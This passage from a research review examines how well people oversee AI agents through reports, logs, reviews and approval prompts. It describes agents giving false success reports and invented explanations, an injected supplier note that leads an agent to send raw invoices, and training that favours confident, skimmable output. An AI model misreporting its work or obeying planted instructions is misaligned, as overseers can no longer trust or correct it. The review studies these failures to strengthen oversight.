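False reports and goal errors can occur separately. The agent in the dentist example had the wrong goal but reported nothing false, and an agent with the right goal may claim to have finished when it hasn't. Both studies also cover only programming, where users can at least run the code. Someone whose agent has written to a landlord or chosen an insurance policy may have less to check the report against.

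These results mean that a user who reads only a clear, confident summary has poor evidence that the agent kept to the agreed plan. Comparing the plan with the log would be more reliable. But a departure from the plan doesn't by itself show that something is wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no relationship between how far agents strayed and whether developers later changed their code, though some harmful departures may have gone uncorrected because developers didn't notice them. Agents often change course for good reasons, so the user still has to judge whether a particular change suits the goal.

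### Asking the agent what it did

A user who suspects a problem can ask the agent a question such as "Why did you move my meeting?" But the answer may well be invented, as Shavit and colleagues warned, because the agent can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected its decision.

Asking an agent what it did ("Which events in my calendar did you change?") is safer than asking it why ("Why did you do it that way?"). Xu and colleagues also put their questions to copies of the agents that still had the record of the run, and the copies answered 93.6% of them correctly. An agent can look up which events it changed, but the reason for a change may not be in the record.

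The user still has to suspect something first. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14. When the user asked how the number had risen so suddenly, the agent counted again and found 10. The dentist agent's report would not prompt such a question unless the user happened to remember the meeting on Thursday.

In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, fixing the problem after a user objected took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. In a tenth of cases, it took more than half an hour. That may be acceptable when the result is working software, but it is a long time for a small task such as moving a dentist appointment.

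### How much to show

The argument for showing users everything is that nobody can predict which detail will expose a goal error, so any shortened record may omit the one the user needs. Shavit and colleagues pointed out that showing what the agent received from websites and other programs can also help users notice when someone is manipulating the agent.

Users won't read everything. The terminal text in Xu and colleagues' study averaged about 25,000 characters, almost four times the length of the agents' messages, and still left out much of the full record. People find even basic traces cumbersome to check. If a product displays thousands of words that hardly anyone reads, the deployer can claim to be transparent while users are no better informed. A long trace may even reassure users, because it looks as though someone could have checked it.

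Choosing better what to include in agents' messages would help users without giving them more to read. Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the agents' messages at about the same total length. With the rewritten messages, readers answered about 8 percentage points more of the questions correctly. This shows that better reports are possible, but not that agents would write them unprompted.

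For most everyday tasks, the best default is probably a short report that lists everything the agent changed, taken from the log and written in plain language. For the dentist appointment, the list would include "Moved budget meeting to Friday; notified 4 people", and most users would see the problem immediately. Users who want to investigate could open the full log, and any reasoning the developer makes available, with one click. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also suggest marking claims of success that no logged action verified, and showing which planned steps don't appear in the log.

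A list of changes can't reveal every goal error. If an agent books the cheapest flight for a user who cared more about the departure time, the list will show one booking, as expected, so the agent would also have to state which preference it acted on. A list compiled at the end also comes too late for irreversible actions. For those, the product would have to show the relevant entry, and preferably the reason for it, before the agent acts.

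## Whether people find the errors when they review or watch

A complete and honest record of an agent's work is useful only if the user reads it and recognises the error. In the survey described earlier, heavy agent users said how noticeable they thought various failures were. In a few experiments, people have instead looked for errors, either after the agent had finished or while it was working.

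The main result of an experiment on error detection is the detection rate, but it means little without the false alarm rate, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Confidence matters too, since a user who feels sure the work is right has no reason to check further.

### Reviewing a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. The agent's trace lists the planned steps, describes each action, includes screenshots, and ends with a summary and an answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

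In an initial study, researchers watched people use the agent on three tasks at once. The tasks were to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online basket, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser at any point. Even so, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

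The errors were small and easy to miss. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for two side dishes and believed the trace, which listed three items as added, but the basket contained only two.

One of the aquarium errors was close to a goal error. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The other ten missed it, and nothing in the agent's arithmetic would have looked wrong to them.

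Some people noticed a problem and didn't correct it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. The second decision, like the hotel choices in Zhou and colleagues' study, is hard to call a mistake. An experimenter also can't always tell whether a participant missed an error or just didn't mind it.

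Participants found the trace repetitive and hard to pick up again after doing something else, so the researchers tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed. Participants imagined that they had set a task and come back to find it finished, then judged whether the answer was correct. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one.

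Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the specification. However, each display came with its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The specification also took the longest, about 525 seconds per task, compared with about 390 for each of the others.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order without showing that it misread a price on one of them. Goal errors might be different, because a wrong goal can change the whole sequence of steps. One participant said the flowchart wouldn't help find errors unless an entire step rested on a wrong assumption, which roughly describes a goal error. The flowchart did worst in this study but might do better on goal errors, which the study didn't test.

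### A redesign that raised confidence more than accuracy

The researchers then built the specification into the original interface. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't tell, or a red cross if the agent had found that it failed. The interface listed the agent's assumptions below the requirements, for example that the user wanted the most common breed of dog. Clicking an item highlighted the relevant parts of the trace and of a screenshot.

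Twelve new participants each reviewed four finished runs with the original interface and four with the redesigned one. Half of the runs had ended in a wrong answer. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. The counts below are calculated from the averages published by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
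| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the redesign but didn't find any more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The gain was 0.18 standard deviations, but with so few participants, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement.

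The rise in confidence is more worrying because it was largest when people accepted a wrong answer, although this estimate is also imprecise. With the redesign, people were on average more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one.

The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly counted as met still got a tick. A similar checklist for the egg purchase might read "found the cheapest eggs" and "placed the order", both ticked. Users would see the misunderstanding at once if they read the requirements, but the ticks would reassure anyone who only glanced at them.

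Catching about half of the errors is still worth something. If a share $w$ of an agent's results are wrong, and the user has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

$$\frac{w(1-d)}{w(1-d) + (1-w)(1-f)}$$

At the original interface's rates ($d = 54\%$, $f = 8\%$), if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, about 5% of the accepted results are wrong. Reviewing therefore roughly halves the errors that get through, but it takes nearly four minutes per result.

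That result is probably optimistic for everyday use, because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in ordinary life, especially when little was at stake.

### Code that passes its checks

Programming gives people more ways to test an agent's work. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without much thought. Some had done so deliberately because the task didn't matter much. Others realised only afterwards that they had, as when one discovered that an AI system had cited a nonexistent article. Several said they mainly checked whether the result worked.

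The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent, two under each of three conditions:

- The agent's code was correct.
- The code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the less obvious requirements but passed the automatic checks.
- The code failed the checks visibly, and a comment pointed out the problem.

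The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

Participants readily recognised the visible failures. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

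On the easiest task, the agent's function for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the error, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect. Their figures resemble the chain of conditions for stopping a goal error, but the values are measured rather than invented.

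| Stage reached | Cases | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| Participant checked more than the study required | 65 | 92% |
| Check related to a specific risk in the task | 40 | 62% |
| Check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They missed more defects through their choice of what to check than at any other step. Nearly everyone did some checking, but often they just reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

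Participants were almost as confident about the defects they missed as about the ones they fixed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in place (79%). In the first half of the experiment, their average confidence was 4.30 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't fix.

Halfway through, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. They were better at recognising defects in the second half, though they didn't check more often. One participant said the results had made them suspect that the tasks contained a trap. Someone using a shopping agent at home has no such reason for suspicion, so the 28% from the first half may be a better guide to ordinary use than the overall 39%.

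Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. Product designers might therefore learn more by asking users "How carefully did you check this?" than by asking "Are you sure?" But they would have to compare each answer with the same user's usual answers, because people who generally rated themselves highly were not more thorough than others.

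### Looking for signs of inattention

If a product could detect that a user wasn't paying attention, it could hold back the next important action. To see whether this might work, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch.

Across all the silent defects, people's eyes settled on about 147 points a minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they missed it. But people who fixed one defect and missed the other had slightly more of these fixations per minute when they succeeded. The overall difference may therefore come from differences between people rather than from how carefully they checked.

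No usable measure of heart rate or breathing differed reliably between defects people fixed and defects they missed, or between correct and flawed code. The pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use.

Simpler measures did better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. They also went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed a defect and 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, but they could equally have been away from the computer. Finding a defect also creates more work, so some of the extra time on these tasks is probably a result of finding the defect rather than a cause.

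### How much expertise helps

Participants with more programming experience fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. The correlation between proficiency and success was modest (ρ = 0.34), and the beginners' figure is only two defects out of twelve. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who can't read the code has to rely on whether it seems to work.

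People who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did. So users may not get better at catching errors just by using agents more.

The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. This is a problem for a safeguard that relies on users, because people most want agents for work they can't do themselves. One participant understood what the program should produce but not all of the code, so they accepted the code and ran the test cases.

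People can often recognise obvious goal errors without technical knowledge. But when the error is in a detail, such as which customers a program should count as active, the user may need to read the code to find out what the agent decided.

### Watching the agent work

Watching an agent live has an advantage over reviewing a finished run because the user might still prevent the harm. In the interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced developers described both monitoring agents in real time and reviewing their work afterwards.

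*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people supervise an agent on manipulative websites. The researchers built 16 sites, each with one deceptive design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data or an extra item slipped into the basket. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight, watching recordings so that the agent's behaviour stayed constant. They could pause the video, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task to stop the agent.

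According to the paper's text, people in 14 of 16 tasks were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. The published percentages show this for only 10 tasks. People fell for it more often when supervising in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided it either way.

The comparison also attributes the agent's good behaviour to people. In an earlier phase, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations without help and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The average of the published percentages differs clearly between these two groups of tasks.

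| What Operator did in the earlier phase | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a participant could have avoided most of the manipulations in the first group by letting the video play. The five tasks in the second group test supervision better, and participants still fell for nearly half of the manipulations in them. When a site misleadingly suggested that participants had to register an account, only 25% avoided it while supervising, compared with 40% when working alone, and some regarded registration as normal.

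Participants also avoided manipulations because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task counted as a success whether or not they had spotted the manipulation. Stopping at the first surprise may be sensible when a mistake would be serious, but the study's main measure didn't penalize unfinished tasks, so a user nervous enough to stop every task early would have scored perfectly.

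Participants tended to look only at the item or page that the agent had chosen, which may be the more important finding for goal errors. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and decided that the bags might be too small. Another hadn't seen the other products.

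Even an attentive user could miss a goal error if they see only the steps the agent took and not the alternatives. The cheapest flight, for example, may look fine until the user sees one that leaves at a better time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem in reviews of finished runs, where participants wanted to know which sources and options the agent hadn't explored.

Operator's display made errors harder to notice. Eight of the 22 participants described switching between a panel with the agent's text and one with its actions, and sometimes missed actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but wasn't sure. People have less attention left to judge whether the agent's actions are right when they are still working out what it is doing.

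### Preventing problems and catching them

Different ways of supervising an agent may affect different stages of the chain. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants on the live web. The strategies differed in how they split the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user.

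The choice of strategy affected whether users encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but users' ability to step in when one occurred did not improve by as much. Participants did not rate any strategy best on every measure.

Agreeing on a plan can prevent a misunderstanding without making the user more alert later. It could even make them less alert if they assume the agent will keep to the plan. Chen and colleagues also found that having the means to intervene wasn't enough, because participants still had to recognise, while the agent was running, when their judgment was needed.

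Like the redesigned trace, the interface tested in *Task-State Governance* (2026) improved how people felt about their supervision without measurably improving the supervision itself. In the study, 37 people supervised the same replayed run through two interfaces. They rated their control over recovery higher when they could govern the recorded state of the task (5.56, compared with 4.63). But they took a median of 85 seconds to intervene with that interface and 66 seconds with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

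### Whose goal it was

Most of these experiments tested errors that people could judge against somebody else's instructions.

| Study | Participants | Type of error | Result | Had participants set the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, live tasks | 12 | Execution errors, and some assumptions close to goal errors | 3 of 6 noticed the estimated price | No, except for one extra task each |
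| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, finished runs | 12 in each of two studies | Wrong answers, mostly from execution errors | Caught 39–65% with three displays, then 54% with both full interfaces | No, they imagined that they had |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Execution errors in code | Fixed 39% of silent defects | No |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 | Harmful content (manipulative websites) | Avoided 25–100%, depending on the manipulation | No |
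| Chen and colleagues | 48 | Problematic actions in general | Strategy affected exposure more than correction | Unclear |

The samples are also small compared with the 1,053 testers in an experiment on approval prompts. None of the studies included a planted goal error in a task participants had chosen themselves, which is the case that matters most here.

People would probably do better on their own tasks, because they already know what they want, including things they never wrote down, and don't have to keep comparing the result with a brief. When a site in Tang and colleagues' study slipped an extra item into the basket, 70% of the people working alone noticed and corrected it. One said they would have removed it because they had meant to buy one item. By comparison, only 20% avoided manipulations such as hidden information. An extra item conflicts with what the user is trying to do in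 a way that a clause about data sharing doesn't.

Participants in the specification study also disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions, and three would have changed them if they had been doing the task to their own standards. An actual user who disagreed in this way would be catching a goal error, but the same disagreement might count as irrelevant or even as a false alarm when scored against the study's official answers.

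*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) includes a similar example from actual use. A user described telling an agent that it should have used Google search because the information was available there. The user could correct the agent because they had knowledge about the task that the agent lacked.

But knowing what you want helps only with errors that conflict with it. It wouldn't help a parent notice that the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket. People's goals also change during a task. In the live tasks with Magentic-UI, several participants changed what they were asking for after seeing some results. This can be a reasonable response to new information, but it may also lead a user to accept the agent's choice as what they wanted all along. The participant who approved the bin bags had second thoughts only after looking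 at the website again.

Users may catch fewer errors in everyday use than in these experiments because they have less motivation to look. Half of the answers in the redesign experiment were wrong, two thirds of the coding tasks began with flawed code, and every website that Tang and colleagues built was manipulative, so participants often had something to find. They had also agreed to spend an hour or so looking and had little else to do, but people in Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked, or reading little of what it did unless something broke. Users do have more at stake in their own purchases than in an experiment, and some said they checked important work more carefully, but an agent appeals to users mainly because it lets them stop thinking about the task.

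Users' ability to check an agent may also weaken over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the capacities that oversight requires. The experiments described here were too short to measure this effect, since none followed people over weeks of normal use.

A rough calculation shows how these two influences might combine. Suppose that participants in an experiment review every result and catch 54% of the errors, and that users, because they know their own goals, catch 90% (an invented figure) of the goal errors in the results they review. Users would still catch fewer errors overall than the participants if they reviewed less than 60% of the results, because $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. If they reviewed one result in five, they would catch 18%.

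## What approval prompts catch, and why scrutiny declines

If Operator had asked for approval before buying the eggs, the user could have stopped the purchase with one click. But an approval prompt helps only if people refuse the actions they should, and in the largest experiment on this, most participants didn't.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported the experiment in August 2026, in the post announcing that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code by default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the experiment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour.

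Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

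| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers would have added little as a second line of defence. They refused about 5% of the commands that got past the check, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The early figure is in some ways more worrying, because about five out of six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had much time to tire of prompts.

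### Poor judgment or a habit of approving

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate, so we can't tell whether they failed to recognise danger or were in the habit of approving.

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. If $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, a standard measure of how well someone tells dangerous commands from harmless ones is

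$$d' = z(d) - z(f)$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who refuses dangerous and harmless commands equally often has a $d'$ of 0. The table shows three imaginary testers who all refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands. The last column shows the percentage of dangerous commands each would refuse if they became cautious enough to refuse 10% of harmless ones, but got no better at telling the two apart.

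| Harmless commands refused | Dangerous commands refused | $d'$ | Dangerous commands refused if more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 13.6% | 0 | 10% |
| 3% | 13.6% | 0.8 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 13.6% | 2.0 | 76% |

The first tester is guessing and needs prompts that explain more. The third can recognise danger quite well but almost never refuses anything, so refusing more often would help a great deal. The actual testers could have resembled any of the three, or they could have been a mixture in which about one in seven read every prompt and the rest read none.

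### What the experiment leaves open

The testers had no work of their own to lose, so some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing they approved could do much harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

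Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on the post, found the point about approvals convincing but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about protection from hidden instructions. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

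The commands were also dangerous in themselves, so testers didn't need to know anyone's goal to recognize the danger. Two smaller studies come closer to testing for goal errors and report both rates.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, an airport trip and the tasks after it. The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

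In one group, 34 people had to approve every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and only 5.9% of the required ones. 79% stopped the agent from announcing publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% stopped it from calling the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody asked for it, but a traveller might well be glad of it, so some of the 40% they allowed may have been welcome help.

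*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless because the problem lies in earlier steps. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approval prompt contains no sign of the error.

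They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt, and each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
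| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

For example, the last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule. By the formula above, $d'$ rises from about 1.3 with the shortest prompt to 1.8 with the last, so people were better at telling the requests apart, not just refusing more often. It is uncertain whether the last version was better than the log, since the 95% interval for the difference in harmful approvals ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 more. The last version also gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

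Participants in both studies did far better than Anthropic's testers. They read descriptions in ordinary language, and their only task was to judge the prompts. They should have refused 39% of the requests in Yan's study and half in the other, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no study seems to have varied them one at a time.

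### What people do with prompts in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though that rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also reports which settings users choose, and these are clearer evidence that they want fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

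Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any command, and another 43% allow anything run through a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything by writing a short program. A person with either kind of rule may still see prompts and feel in control.

People report similar behavior themselves. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that of 16 people screened for a study of permissions, only three read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Among the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

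People still treat some prompts more carefully than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 67.3% said they were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. Catching a goal error requires the second habit, but both figures are self-reported.

Reading a prompt carefully isn't always enough to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which people without technical training usually can't evaluate. Even experts may learn little from the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but allows any code in the file to run. The paper also examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user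 review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fell into both groups.

### Careless, or watching differently

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping), compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions.

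Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. Users can stay in control without approving every action, and for software other methods may work better. A programmer who works in an isolated copy of a project can let the agent make mistakes and discard them afterwards.

However, interruptions could rise without anyone watching more closely. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but users who turn prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, and their turns may be longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction set off about 12 actions in sessions where the user seemed expert at the task, and about five where the user seemed a novice. If turns lengthen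 similarly as users gain experience with the product, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions ($0.05/5$), and experienced users about 0.75 times ($0.09/12$). This is only a rough check because it combines two different measures of experience, but it shows that a higher interruption rate per turn needn't mean a higher rate per action.

Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections presumably concerned goal errors, but nobody counted how many. The study also has no record of errors for which users should have interrupted the agent but didn't.

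The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these people must have averaged about five sessions a day. Others may have tried the product, found that they couldn't supervise it and left.

There is better evidence that knowing the subject helps people recover from problems. In sessions that ran into errors or failed tests, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. But these problems were already visible, so the figures provide little evidence about whether people notice hidden ones.

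Most plausibly, many experienced users are watching differently, which protects them against some errors better than others. Someone watching can stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but probably can't interrupt a purchase that takes one step. Anthropic adds that the shift from approving to watching may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

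### Why attention fades

Industrial automation raised the same problem long before AI agents. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to take over. The operator then has to step in when the system fails, which is when the work is hardest and they are least prepared.

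Someone who has written a program line by line knows why each part is there and would notice at once if a change made no sense. If an agent wrote the program, the user has to work out why each part is there when the approval prompt appears.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain complacency, the tendency to check a trusted system too little, as a result of limited attention. When other work competes for their attention, people shift it away from whatever seems to be running well. Telling users to be attentive therefore won't help much while they have other things to do, as most people using an agent do.

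People often miss rare targets, even when looking for them is their only task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, baggage scans and road hazards. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets appear in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

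The causes seem to differ between tasks. One is habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" begin to give that answer too quickly. Clicking "approve" for the fiftieth time is much the same. Another cause is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention.

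When unwanted actions are rare, people also have a reason to refuse less often. Suppose someone refuses 59.6% of unwanted actions and 5.9% of wanted ones, like the people in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action, but only one action in 1,000 is unwanted. They would refuse about 60 actions per 1,000, and on average only 0.6 of those refusals would be correct. After a few weeks, most people would conclude that refusing is pointless. So in everyday use with a reliable agent, the refusal rate for unwanted actions would probably fall below 59.6%, even if users never got tired.

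The sizes of these effects may not carry over from searching images to reading prompts, because a payment request can be more obvious than a faint spot on a scan.

### The case that agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users do less of the underlying work, so they lose practice. They also spend less time looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. People who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skills to check the agent's work.

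They add that training could make this worse. A tired user approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. If a developer treats approval as a sign that the agent did well, training on these approvals favours agents that produce more output like this, even if the developer doesn't intend it. That weakens the next user's scrutiny further.

Research on automation and on other uses of AI gives some support for the loss of practice, but much of that research doesn't involve people supervising agents. One result the paper cites, on reduced brain connectivity, comes from people writing essays with a language model, and the paper calls that evidence initial. It presents the training loop as a possibility and doesn't show it happening in any product.

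One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users could be an early sign of adaptation, but evidence that those users also catch more errors would make this much more convincing.

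Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Friction at important moments, such as asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Careful choice of which actions need approval, with related actions grouped so that users can review them together.
- Monitoring of the oversight itself, for instance by planting known errors to see whether users catch them.
- Training, including regular practice at the task without AI.
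- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Roles in which the overseer has the right expertise and doesn't gain from approving.

The last two are meant for workplaces. Someone supervising their own grocery order has nobody to rotate with, and they both benefit from the order and approve it. Ordinary users therefore depend mostly on the product's design.

### Whether fewer and better prompts would work

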